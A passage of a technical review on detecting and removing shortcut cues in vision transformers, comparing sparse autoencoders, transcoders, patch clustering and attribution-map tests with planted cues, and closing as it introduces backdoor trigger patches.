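A layer can represent more features than it has neurons (here, the entries of a token's vector) by giving each feature its own direction. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features. Water has the direction (1, 0), feathers have (0, 1) and printed text has (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for both water and text, so we cannot tell from its value alone which of them is in the image.

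A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the whole vector $x$ as a sum of a few features from a long list:

$$x = \sum_j f_j(x)\, n_j + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here the unit vector $n_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j(x)$ is how active the feature is. The term $b$ is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both this error and the total activity of the features, so most activities end up at zero. A common variant, the top-K autoencoder, keeps only the K largest activities.

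In the example, the vector (3, 4) equals 3 × water + 4 × feathers, with a total activity of 7. It also equals 5 × text, with a total activity of 5, so the penalty favours this second description. If the image actually shows a feathered bird on water, the autoencoder then detects text that is not there. In a real model, vectors with 768 entries leave more room for separate directions, so two descriptions should fit the same vector exactly less often, but training can still favour a shorter description that is wrong.

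An autoencoder can also miss a cue because it learns its features from a particular set of images. One trained on everyday photographs may have no feature for a hospital's tag, and the tag's influence would then be spread over other features or left in the error term. The autoencoders in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) left up to 15% of the variance in the vectors unexplained, which is enough to include a rare cue.

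In the same work, however, the researchers and 16 non-experts both found the features easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. They judged features and neurons by the image patches that activated them most, without knowing which were which. The researchers also annotated about 6,600 features from three models, and their examples include features that respond to watermarks.

### Removing features for hair colour and backgrounds

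Joseph and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, which uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels. Each autoencoder has 49,152 features, 64 for every entry in the vector. A typical patch token activated 300 to 700 of them, which is "a few" only relative to the total.

To find the features for a cue, Joseph and colleagues divided the training images into those with the cue, $D_A$, and those without it, $D_{\bar A}$. They selected every feature whose average activity was higher in the first set by more than a threshold $\tau$:

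$$F = \big\{\, j \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{D_A}[f_j] > \mathbb{E}_{D_{\bar A}}[f_j] + \tau \,\big\}$$

They then set the selected features to zero in one layer at a time and measured CLIP's accuracy. In CelebA, the task was to recognise gender and the cue was blond hair. In Waterbirds, the cue was the background. They chose $\tau$ on validation images under two rules. The strict rule looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together, while the relaxed rule put the worst group first and allowed the other groups to lose up to 4%. The best worst-group accuracies across layers and autoencoders were:

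| Change to the model | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78% | 22.43% |
| Neurons removed, strict rule | 78.89% | 22.43% |
| Features removed, strict rule | 81.11% | 24.61% |
| Random features removed, relaxed rule | 78.89% | 22.59% |
| Neurons removed, relaxed rule | 80.56% | 22.43% |
| Features removed, relaxed rule | 86.67% | 36.60% |

The gains under the strict rule are small. The CelebA percentages change in steps of about 0.56 points, which implies that the worst group has 180 images, so the rise from 77.78% to 81.11% is only six more correct answers. The table reports the best result from up to 60 combinations of layer and autoencoder for the CelebA features, but from only 12 layers for the neurons. Random features had about as many chances to improve by luck and hardly did, so luck probably does not explain the larger gains under the relaxed rule.

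On Waterbirds, the selection rule can wrongly select core features because background and bird type are correlated in the training images. About 85% of the training images with water show a waterbird, compared with about 1% of those with land. Suppose a "duck bill" feature has an activity of 1 on every waterbird, and a "lake" feature has an activity of 0.6 on every water background. The average difference between water and land images is about 0.84 for the bill and 0.6 for the lake. A threshold of 0.7 would select only the bill, which is a core feature, and a threshold of 0.5 would select both. Tuning $\tau$ on validation accuracy reduces the harm but cannot separate the two features. Comparing waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land would remove this confusion, because both sets would contain the same type of bird.

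Printed text allowed a cleaner comparison. Joseph and colleagues added misleading words to photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and compared the images with and without the words, so that only the text differed. They selected 495 features, about 1% of the total in the last layer. Setting these features to zero raised accuracy on three collections of images with misleading text (from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67%, and 54% to 79%) and lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by only 0.7 points. The better pairing may explain the larger effect, but a local mark like text may also be easier to isolate than a whole background.

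Both experiments needed images already sorted by the cue. They show that a researcher who suspects a shortcut can find features that encode it, and that removing those features changes the predictions. Finding a shortcut by browsing the list without a suspicion is harder, because many features barely affect the output. When Joseph and colleagues strongly amplified each of 12,000 features in the last layer, only 1,322 had a clear and concentrated effect on CLIP's choice among 5,000 words. Some of the others may act only in combination or represent concepts missing from those 5,000 words.

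### Cross-layer transcoders

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, propose a way to search for shortcuts without sorting the images first. Their tool is the cross-layer transcoder, which other researchers developed for language models. A sparse autoencoder describes a vector at one point in the network. A transcoder instead imitates a computation: it reads the input to a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output by way of a few active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the predicted output of its own layer and of every later one:

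$$z^{l} = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, z^{l'}$$

Here $x^l$ is the input to the feed-forward block in layer $l$, $\hat{y}^{\,l}$ is the predicted output, and $z^l$ contains the feature activations. The function $\phi$ sets small values to zero. Chen and colleagues trained transcoders with 6,144 features per layer on ImageNet photographs, for two CLIP models, a DINO model and a ViT-B/16 trained with labels.

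After training, the matrices are the same for every image. The connection between two features can therefore be read directly from the weights, as the match between what feature $s$ writes and what a later feature $t$ reads:

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The sum runs over the layers between the two features. Suppose a "graffiti" feature writes (1, 0.5) in one layer and (1, −0.5) in the next, for a total of (2, 0). If a later "freight car" feature reads in the direction (0.8, 0.6), the weight between them is 1.6. A "wheel" feature that writes a total of (0.5, 0.5) has a weight of 0.7 to the same "freight car" feature.

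A large weight has no effect if the two features are never active together. All features share the residual stream, so two unrelated ones can have matching directions by accident. Chen and colleagues call this interference, and they correct for it by multiplying each weight by the share of the data on which both features are active:

$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = P(a_s > 0 \text{ and } a_t > 0)\; w_{s \to t}$$

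If graffiti and freight car are active together in 1 of 10,000 cases, and wheel and freight car in 8 of 10,000, the corrected weights are 0.00016 for graffiti and 0.00056 for wheel, so wheel now ranks above graffiti.

To test the corrected weights, the researchers took 50 ImageNet classes and replaced the ten most strongly connected concepts for each class with their averages. Accuracy changed as follows:

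| Concepts replaced | CLIP | DINO | ViT-B/16, trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten random concepts | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by original weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by joint activity alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by corrected weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The corrected weights identify concepts that matter to the predictions, most clearly in CLIP. The test covers the most important concepts for each class, presumably mostly core features, so it does not show that the weights are equally reliable for rare shortcuts.

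Transcoders imitate only the feed-forward blocks and reflect attention indirectly, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A shortcut that depends mainly on attention could therefore be missing from the graph.

### High weight and low co-occurrence

To find shortcuts for a class, Chen and colleagues first pick the feature that most influences the class score. They then take photographs of the class from ImageNet and two other collections, and count how often each earlier concept is active in the same images as that feature. They call a concept "spurious" if its weight is high but its count is low, "causal" if both are high, and "non-discriminative" if its weight is low but its count is high. For a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the spurious concepts included graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both cues with a convolutional network.

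Although this definition seems to contradict the usual one, in which a shortcut is a cue that often accompanies the class in the training data, the bird feeder fits both because they can refer to different proportions. Chen and colleagues' rule measures the share of a class's images that contain the cue, and only about 15% of the hummingbird training images clearly show a feeder. A cue's value for prediction depends instead on the share of images containing the cue that belong to the class. For hummingbird feeders that share is 100% in the training data because, as Neuhaus and colleagues point out, they appear in no other class.

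The two proportions do not always differ so much. Assuming that the model gives every concept a high weight, the rule would label these cases as follows:

| Concept and class | Class images with the concept | Images with the concept that belong to the class | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder, hummingbird (ImageNet) | 15% | 100% | Spurious |
| Water, waterbird (Waterbirds) | 95% | about 85% | Causal |
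| Bright throat, hummingbird (invented) | 20% | 95% | Spurious |

The rule correctly flags the feeder as a shortcut. It would miss the water, because the water appears behind nearly every waterbird. It would also wrongly flag a bright throat patch, which is part of the bird but visible in few photographs.

Chen and colleagues define spurious concepts as rare "in the unbiased environment". If such an environment were available, this definition would solve the problem with water, because waterbirds would appear there equally often on land and on water. Combining three collections of photographs is a step in this direction, and it should help with watermarks that are common in only one of them. It helps less with habitats, since most photographs of ducks show water whichever collection they come from.

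Interference also makes the search results hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues use the term "global weight" for both the original and the corrected weight. If the search uses the original weight, interference can also produce a high weight with little joint activity, so some "spurious" concepts may have no influence on the class. If it uses the corrected weight, the correction has already lowered the ranking of rare cues, as it did for the graffiti in the example. Removing a flagged concept and measuring the class score would distinguish a real shortcut from interference.

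Two selected examples are also weak evidence that the method can discover shortcuts. The researchers already knew about these two from earlier work, and because nobody planted the cues, there is no complete list of shortcuts to check the results against. The examples also do not show how many harmless concepts the rule would flag across all 1,000 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues' full list of spurious components would allow a much larger test, although a concept missing from that list could still be a real shortcut. The search is also only partly automatic, because people must look at the images for each concept to decide what it represents.

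Co-occurrence statistics can suggest possible shortcuts without any claim about a model. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to sort the concepts in a labelled image collection into target, context and bias. It recovers the background bias in Waterbirds and finds biases in ImageNet that nobody had annotated. Researchers can then test whether a particular classifier relies on these biases.

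### Removing graffiti and bird feeders

The residual replacement model gives better evidence that a ViT-B/16 relies on graffiti and feeders. This method connects sparse autoencoder features from layer to layer and estimates how much each feature affects the class score through those in the next layer. For a photograph of a freight car, the features for graffiti, a container and a wheel had the most influence on the final "freight car" feature.

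The researchers examined seven ImageNet classes with cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported. Besides graffiti and feeders, these included eucalyptus for "koala", a water jet for "fireboat" and a tennis court or player for "racket". For each class, they traced the features in one image that contained the cue, picked out the feature for the cue by hand, and switched it off. They then measured how well the model separated real images of the object from images that showed only the cue:

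| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original ViT-B/16 | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One feature removed per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

SpuFix, Neuhaus and colleagues' correction, uses all the training images of a class to find the direction of the cue. Removing a single feature found in a single image did almost as well. This is direct evidence that the model relies on the cue, because the images on which its predictions improved do not contain the class object. The experiment did not compare the seven chosen features with others from the same layer, so it does not show how specific the effect is to those seven.

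*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* confirms known shortcuts and locates them inside the network. The search began with a known cue and an image containing it, so the results provide little evidence of how often a person would notice an unknown shortcut among the features.

The choice of comparison images can cause a method to miss a shortcut. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) trace the circuit of connections that a model needs for a class by comparing each photograph with a copy in which software has painted over the object and kept the background. Connections that carry only the background are equally active in both images, so the method tends to leave them out. Their absence from the circuit is therefore not evidence that the model ignores backgrounds.

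### Waterbirds on land

Chen and colleagues also used their transcoders to remove the background shortcut from a linear classifier on top of CLIP ViT-B/32. They traced the concepts that influenced predictions on training images with water and on those with land. They kept the concepts common to both sets, on the assumption that these describe the birds, and replaced the rest with their averages. The published accuracies cover two of the four groups:

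| Method | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random active concepts removed | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

SpLiCE represents CLIP's final image vector as a combination of a few words, and a person then removes words such as "bamboo" and "forest". The BatchTopK version of the autoencoder limits the number of active features across a whole batch of images rather than in each vector.

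The transcoder raised accuracy on waterbirds on land by 23 points, while the ordinary sparse autoencoder raised it by 5 with the same selection rule. But both groups in the table have land backgrounds, so the gains could also arise if removing the selected concepts simply added a constant to the waterbird score on every image. More waterbirds on land would then be labeled correctly and a few landbirds on land would be mislabeled, as in the last row. Removing random concepts seems to have caused a similar shift in the opposite direction.

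Accuracy on images of landbirds on water would distinguish the two explanations, because a general shift towards predicting "waterbird" would lower it. The head-removal experiments included this group, and accuracy on it rose, so those results are stronger evidence about the background even where the gains were smaller.

The removal step also needs training images sorted by background, so it is separate from the search for unknown shortcuts. Because most of the water images show waterbirds, concepts that occur only in those images may include parts of the birds, as in the duck bill example.

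### Clusters of images and their typical patches

*Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, by Lukas Kuhn, Sari Sadiya and colleagues, takes a different route that does not train a dictionary of features. It groups the images that a classifier represents in similar ways, then looks for patches that set one group apart. The method starts with a ViT-B/16 that the researchers have fine-tuned for a task with two classes, and a separate set of validation images:

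1. It averages each image's patch tokens after the last layer, reduces the result to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, and divides the images into two clusters.
2. It takes the 20 images closest to the centre of each cluster.
3. It compares the patches of these images by their keys in the last attention layer, averaged over the 12 heads, and keeps the 200 most distinctive patches from each cluster.
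4. A model that can describe images writes a caption for each patch, and a language model condenses the captions into a possible shortcut.
5. A person, or an automatic score, decides which cluster contains the shortcut.

The score for how distinctive a patch is, which the researchers call its prototypicality, is its average distance from the patches $q$ of the other cluster:

$$P(p) = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{other}}|}\sum_{q \in C_{\text{other}}} \lVert K(p) - K(q) \rVert$$

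Here $K(p)$ is the averaged key of patch $p$. A high score means the patch differs from those in the other cluster. The score does not measure the patch's effect on the prediction, so whether the classifier relies on the patch has to be tested afterwards.

The automatic choice of cluster rests on two expectations about shortcuts. A cluster built around a shortcut should contain mostly one class, and the classifier should be confidently wrong about the few images from the other class. For each cluster, Kuhn and colleagues calculate

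$$S = h + e^{-b_{\text{main}}} + \big(1 - e^{-b_{\text{other}}}\big)$$

where $h$ runs from 0 for an even mixture of classes to 1 for a single class, and $b$ is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer. They calculate the Brier score separately for the cluster's main class and for its other class.

In an invented example, 200 benign and 200 malignant skin images fall into two clusters. The first has 95 benign and 5 malignant images, and the classifier gives all of them a 0.9 probability of being benign. Here $h$ is 0.71, the Brier scores are 0.01 for benign images and 0.81 for malignant ones, and the total is 0.71 + 0.99 + 0.56 = 2.26. The second cluster has the remaining 105 benign and 195 malignant images, with a Brier score of 0.10 for each class. Its total is 0.07 + 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.07, so the method selects the first cluster.

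The method always selects one of the clusters, even if the classifier uses no shortcut. A cluster of obviously benign moles could also be nearly pure and get confident predictions. The third term should distinguish such a cluster from a shortcut, but it depends on images from the other class that contain the cue, and these can be very rare. In the skin data below, the validation set would have about one such image.

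### Bandages, X-ray markers and watermarks

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, each with a local mark as the shortcut.

**Skin lesions.** The ISIC collection contains photographs of benign and malignant lesions, and many of the benign ones show coloured bandages. The training set had 2,000 images of each class. Bandages appeared in 1,000 of the benign images and 10 of the malignant ones, and all 10 of those malignant images were edited. For testing, the researchers cut bandages out of unused photographs and pasted them onto 100 malignant images, varying the bandages' size, colour and position.

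**Knee X-rays.** The task was to tell healthy knees from knees with moderate arthritis. The researchers planted the cue by adding a marker with the letter L or R to 50% of the healthy images and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. They placed it in different corners and rotated it by up to five degrees. The training set had 1,000 images per class. For each class, the test set had 100 images with a marker and 100 without.

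**Cartons.** The third dataset uses the Chinese watermark on ImageNet's carton photographs. The researchers trained the classifier to distinguish about 300 of these photographs from a similar number of storage chest images, which have no watermark. They then tested it on 100 images of each class, with and without an added watermark.

Once the method has selected a cluster, it trains a simple classifier to recognise patches with similar keys, and drops their tokens from each test image. In a further step, it retrains the model's last layer on the images without these patches. The worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs, were:

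| Dataset | Original | Patches dropped | Patches dropped and last layer retrained | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 51.7% | 61.0% | 74.7% | 66.3% |
| Knee X-rays | 37.3% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 47.7% |
| Cartons | 69.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% | 80.3% |

The second column of figures is the most useful for detection, because dropping patches leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. Dropping them more than doubled worst-group accuracy on the X-rays, strong evidence that the classifier relied on the planted marker. The gains of 9 and 6 points on the other two datasets are less certain, since results varied by 2 to 4 points between runs. Retraining added another 14 and 12 points on those datasets, but it also changes how the model uses the rest of the image.

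Average accuracy also rose by 2.5 to 4.5 points with retraining. The whole process took about two minutes or less on a laptop. The comparison methods use labels for the cue, but some of them perform worse when a group is tiny. One shrinks every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves only ten training images per group for the skin lesions.

Kuhn and colleagues also counted how often the method dropped at least one patch:

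| Dataset | Images with the cue | Images without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 89.6% | 5.0% |
| Knee X-rays | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Cartons | 86.0% | 8.5% |

These are good rates for a method that receives no labels for the cue. They partly measure how well the method recognises the mark, and dropping one patch of a large bandage may leave most of the bandage visible. They also don't show whether the dropped patch was on the mark. For the skin lesions, the researchers checked 200 of the distinctive patches by eye and found the expected bandage in all of them.

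The first clustering step was less accurate than the final result. It put 76.0% of the skin images, 91.6% of the carton images and all of the X-rays in the right cluster. Choosing the 20 most central images and then the most distinctive patches apparently removed many of the errors. A cue in only a few images might not form a cluster, and with two clusters the method can describe only one main division. When the method used three clusters for the skin lesions, worst-group accuracy without retraining fell from 61.0% to 56.7%.

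### Recognising a shortcut from its description

Kuhn and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise the shortcuts from the written descriptions. An earlier user study by Adebayo and colleagues had found that explanations often gave people too little information to recognise shortcuts. In the new study, 50 participants read about each dataset and saw three descriptions from each of three language models, but no images. They had to choose the description most likely to name a shortcut. The descriptions included "Chinese writing or characters on the boxes" and one about blue and yellow circles, which were the coloured bandages.

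On average, participants chose correctly 91.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% expected by chance. Chance was that high because more than one of the three options was often correct. The difference is too large to be luck, so the descriptions were useful to people who had never seen the data.

The task was easier than finding a shortcut in practice. The researchers had checked that the correct cue was always among the options, and all the options came from the cluster that the automatic score had already selected. Participants also knew there was a shortcut to find. The study did not include a classifier without one, so it did not measure how often plausible descriptions would lead people to suspect a harmless feature. Kuhn and colleagues regard 91.2% as a lower bound because experts would also see the patches, but experts would have no guarantee that the right answer is on the list.

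The search was harder on CelebA, which has many correlated features. The distinctive patches showed the colour of clothing, jewellery and neckties instead of gender, and the language model's summaries mentioned ponytails, beards, lipstick and glasses. The researchers used CelebA's 40 labelled attributes to confirm that several of these features were correlated with the classes in the data, but they would have to drop the patches for one feature at a time to show which ones the classifier relied on.

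They left out Waterbirds because their fine-tuned Vision Transformer already had a worst-group accuracy above 90%. As a result, all three successful tests involve marks that cover a limited part of the image. The same approach would be harder to use on a background, since dropping every patch that shows water or forest could remove most of the image and bring back missingness bias.

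## Planted shortcuts: tests with a known answer

Kuhn and colleagues put a marker on knee X-rays themselves, so they could count how often their method found it. Natural shortcuts have no known answer to test against. Planting a cue in the training data provides one for that cue, as long as the researchers also check what the model learned from it.

### What a sound test needs

To test whether attribution maps reveal a classifier's reliance on a hospital tag, a researcher can paste the tag onto the training X-rays of one class, "pneumonia", and train a classifier on them along with the other classes. The classifier may still ignore the tag, so the researcher then pastes it onto new X-rays and measures the spurious score, which is the share of predictions other than "pneumonia" that switch to "pneumonia". A map that doesn't highlight the tag has missed the shortcut if the score is high, but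 may be correct if the score is low.

The researcher also needs a second classifier that does not rely on the tag. Ideally, its training images contain just as many tags, but on randomly chosen X-rays, because a classifier that has never seen a tag could react to it only because it is unfamiliar. If the second classifier's map highlights the tag, the highlight is a false alarm.

Because the researcher chose the tag's location, they know which pixels should be bright. Varying the location helps, because otherwise a method that always brightens the top left corner could score well.

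Suppose two methods produce these results on 100 tagged X-rays:

| Method | Highlights the tag, classifier relies on it | Highlights the tag, classifier ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 10 |

Method B is more useful than method A, even though it misses more cues. If one in five hospital classifiers relies on its tag, a highlight from method B is correct 64% of the time, compared with only 22% for method A. A test that measures only how often each method finds the cue would wrongly rank method A higher.

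### Tags, stripes and blur in convolutional networks

Adebayo and colleagues ran the most complete test of this kind, on a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 but not on a Vision Transformer. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays (five age groups, 12,282 training images), graded arthritis in knee X-rays (five grades, 5,778 training images), or identified dog breeds.

The researchers planted three cues, each tied to a single class: a small tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In the bone-age task, the tag marked the pre-puberty class. They called a model "spurious" if its spurious score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. These thresholds leave out models that rely moderately on a cue, which may be common in practice.

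Let $E_s$ be an attribution map from the spurious model and $E_n$ one from the normal model. As before, $x$ is an image without the cue and $x+c$ is the same image with it. $G$ is the ideal map for a model that relies only on the cue, so it is bright there and dark elsewhere. With a similarity function $S$, the measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | $S\big(E_s(x+c),\, G\big)$ | The map shows the cue the model relies on |
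| Cause for concern | $S\big(E_s(x),\, E_n(x)\big)$ | Without the cue in the image, the flawed model's map looks normal |
| False alarm | $S\big(E_n(x+c),\, E_s(x+c)\big)$ | The normal model's map looks like the flawed model's |
| False alarm, ideal map | $S\big(E_n(x+c),\, G\big)$ | The map shows a cue the model ignores |

Only the first measure should be high. For $S$, Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures window by window. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The results for the tag in the bone-age task were:

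| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network's activation units. Like the other three methods, it highlighted the tag when the model relied on the tag. But its maps for models that ignored the tag also had similarity scores between 0.46 and 0.61 when compared with the ideal map.

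The difference between the first and last rows shows how well a map separates the two kinds of model. Calculated from the published values for all three tasks, it is often close to zero:

| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Dog breeds | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

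For dog breeds, the plain gradient was closer to the ideal tag map when the model ignored the tag than when it used the tag. Clark and colleagues' watermark test had a similar result. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

### Problems with the similarity measure

The structural similarity index makes these numbers hard to interpret. For a window $a$ in one map and the matching window $b$ in the other, it is

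$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ small constants. The final score is the average over all windows. Two black windows get a score of 1, and most of the ideal map is black. If 5% of the windows touch the tag, a completely black map would score about 0.95 even though it shows nothing.

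A sparse map can therefore score high without showing the tag, while noise across the image lowers a map's score even if the map is brightest on the tag. This may partly explain why guided backpropagation scored high on all four measures. Its maps may also depend little on the model. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that such methods hardly respond to changes in a network's later layers. The share of a map's total brightness that falls on the tag would more directly measure whether the map shows the tag.

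For the other three methods, the cause-for-concern values range from 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks, which is weak similarity by Adebayo and colleagues' own guide. The maps of untagged images therefore differed considerably between the spurious and normal models. Under this measure, that difference should count in the methods' favour, yet they conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag.

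Their practical conclusion is still reasonable. Someone checking a hospital's classifier has no normal version to compare it with. The map of an untagged hand may differ from the one a normal model would produce, but nothing in it points to a tag. The low values may not result from the tag, because two normal models trained from different random starting points could also produce quite different maps. Comparing two such models would show how much difference to expect.

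A map of an image without the cue is more useful if it highlights where the cue usually appears. In an example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a classifier learned to distinguish cars from cats using training images in which every car image had a small white square in the top left corner. On test images without the square, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was still in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a gradient map. With only two classes, a missing square is evidence for "cat", so the empty corner can affect the prediction.

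Seeing the same empty corner highlighted in image after image would give a person reason to investigate. This clue depends on the mark having a fixed position, and in a Vision Transformer, a highlighted corner could also be an attention artefact.

### Testing concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested a concept method called TCAV. The user collects images that show a concept and trains a linear probe to recognise it. The probe gives a direction for the concept, and TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a change in that direction.

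For bone age, the researchers used six anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and particular finger joints, with 325 images for each. When they added the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV revealed the model's reliance on it and was less prone to false alarms than the attribution maps. TCAV did not reliably detect the blur. With only the anatomical concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. The test could have missed a real difference because there were so few concepts, but even with more, TCAV would not score a tag unless someone included it as a concept.

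The third approach, influence functions, estimates which training images most affect the model's error on a given test image. For a tagged test image, the spurious model's ranking had more tagged training images near the top. The same happened with stripes and blur. To discover the shortcut this way, a person would have to pick a test image with the cue and then notice what the top training images have in common. The rankings describe the network only approximately, because the researchers calculated them on a simpler model trained to imitate it, whose outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's.

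### The user study

To find out whether explanations help people reject a flawed model, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and did not tell the other. The median ratings were:

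| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No method led participants to reject the flawed model when they had not been told about the cue. The only median rating below the midpoint came from participants who had been told about the cue and saw TCAV scores.

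The explanations had some effect. Among participants who had not been told, the flawed model's median rating fell from 4 with predictions alone to 3 with any of the explanations. For SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model stayed at 4, so the lower rating may reflect the flaw. With influential training images, the normal model also fell to 3, which suggests that people became more cautious about both models.

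The TCAV result has a similar weakness. Telling participants about possible cues lowered the median rating by one point for both the flawed and the normal model, so the gap between them did not change. Participants may therefore have rejected the flawed model as much because they were more cautious in general as because they were better able to recognise the flaw. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so the full distributions could show a clearer difference.

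### FunnyBirds: known parts in a Vision Transformer

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is the most detailed test with known answers for Vision Transformers. It has 50 artificial bird species, built from interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings, and rendered in 50,000 training and 500 test images. Of the six earlier benchmarks that Nishankar and colleagues list, it is the only one that uses synthetic images and includes a Vision Transformer.

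To remove a part, the researchers render the scene again without it, which leaves no black square or smear. They also remove random parts from half of the training images, so the models have already seen incomplete birds. This avoids much of the missingness bias that affects ordinary photographs. The drop in the class score after a part is removed gives that part's true importance.

The researchers tested seven kinds of explanation on a ViT-B/16 with 98% accuracy. One score checks whether an explanation identifies enough parts to determine the species. Another counts unimportant parts and background objects, whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%, and measures how many of them the explanation avoids marking. A third compares the explanation's ranking of the parts with their true importance:

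$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

Here $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for image $n$, so a score of 0.5 means no relation. The table converts this score back to an average correlation and gives the share of unimportant items wrongly marked:

| Method | Necessary parts found | Unimportant items marked | Correlation with true importance | Correct parts for a given class |
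|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer LRP | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 0.15 | – | – |
| Attention rollout | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.52 | – |
| RISE | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Input × gradient | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Chefer LRP combines relevance propagation with the gradients of the attention weights. The first two columns are the closest available equivalent to misses and false alarms for a Vision Transformer. Most methods find the important parts fairly well, but none ranks them accurately, so a map that correctly highlights both a tag and a lung may still be wrong about which matters more.

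The last column tests whether a map changes correctly with the class. For each bird, the researchers chose two other species that each share two different parts with it. The map for each species should give more weight to the parts that species shares with the bird. Guessing would score 0.5, so Grad-CAM's 0.48 on the Vision Transformer is no better than chance. On two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, it scored 0.93 and 0.78. The test does not apply to attention rollout, which is not class-specific.

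A planted tag usually supports one class, so a method that cannot connect parts of an image to classes may highlight the tag without showing which diagnosis it supports. The Grad-CAM result seems to concern the version based on attention weights, so the token-based version that Nishankar and colleagues used could do better.

Small differences in the table may not be meaningful. When Hesse and colleagues trained the Vision Transformer a second time, the overall score changed by 0.035 for Integrated Gradients and 0.039 for input × gradient, and some individual scores changed by more than 0.10.

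FunnyBirds does not test whether a method can detect a shortcut, because its backgrounds are random and removing background objects hardly ever affected the Vision Transformer's class score. But its rendering software can add or remove those objects individually. Researchers could create a shortcut test with very clean image edits by placing one kind of object mainly behind one species and training a second model with the same objects placed at random.

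### Trigger patches

Backdoor attacks are another kind of planted shortcut. An attacker alters a small part of the training data so that a particular pattern, the trigger, makes the model predict a class they chose. *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues) tested whether explanation maps can locate the trigger.

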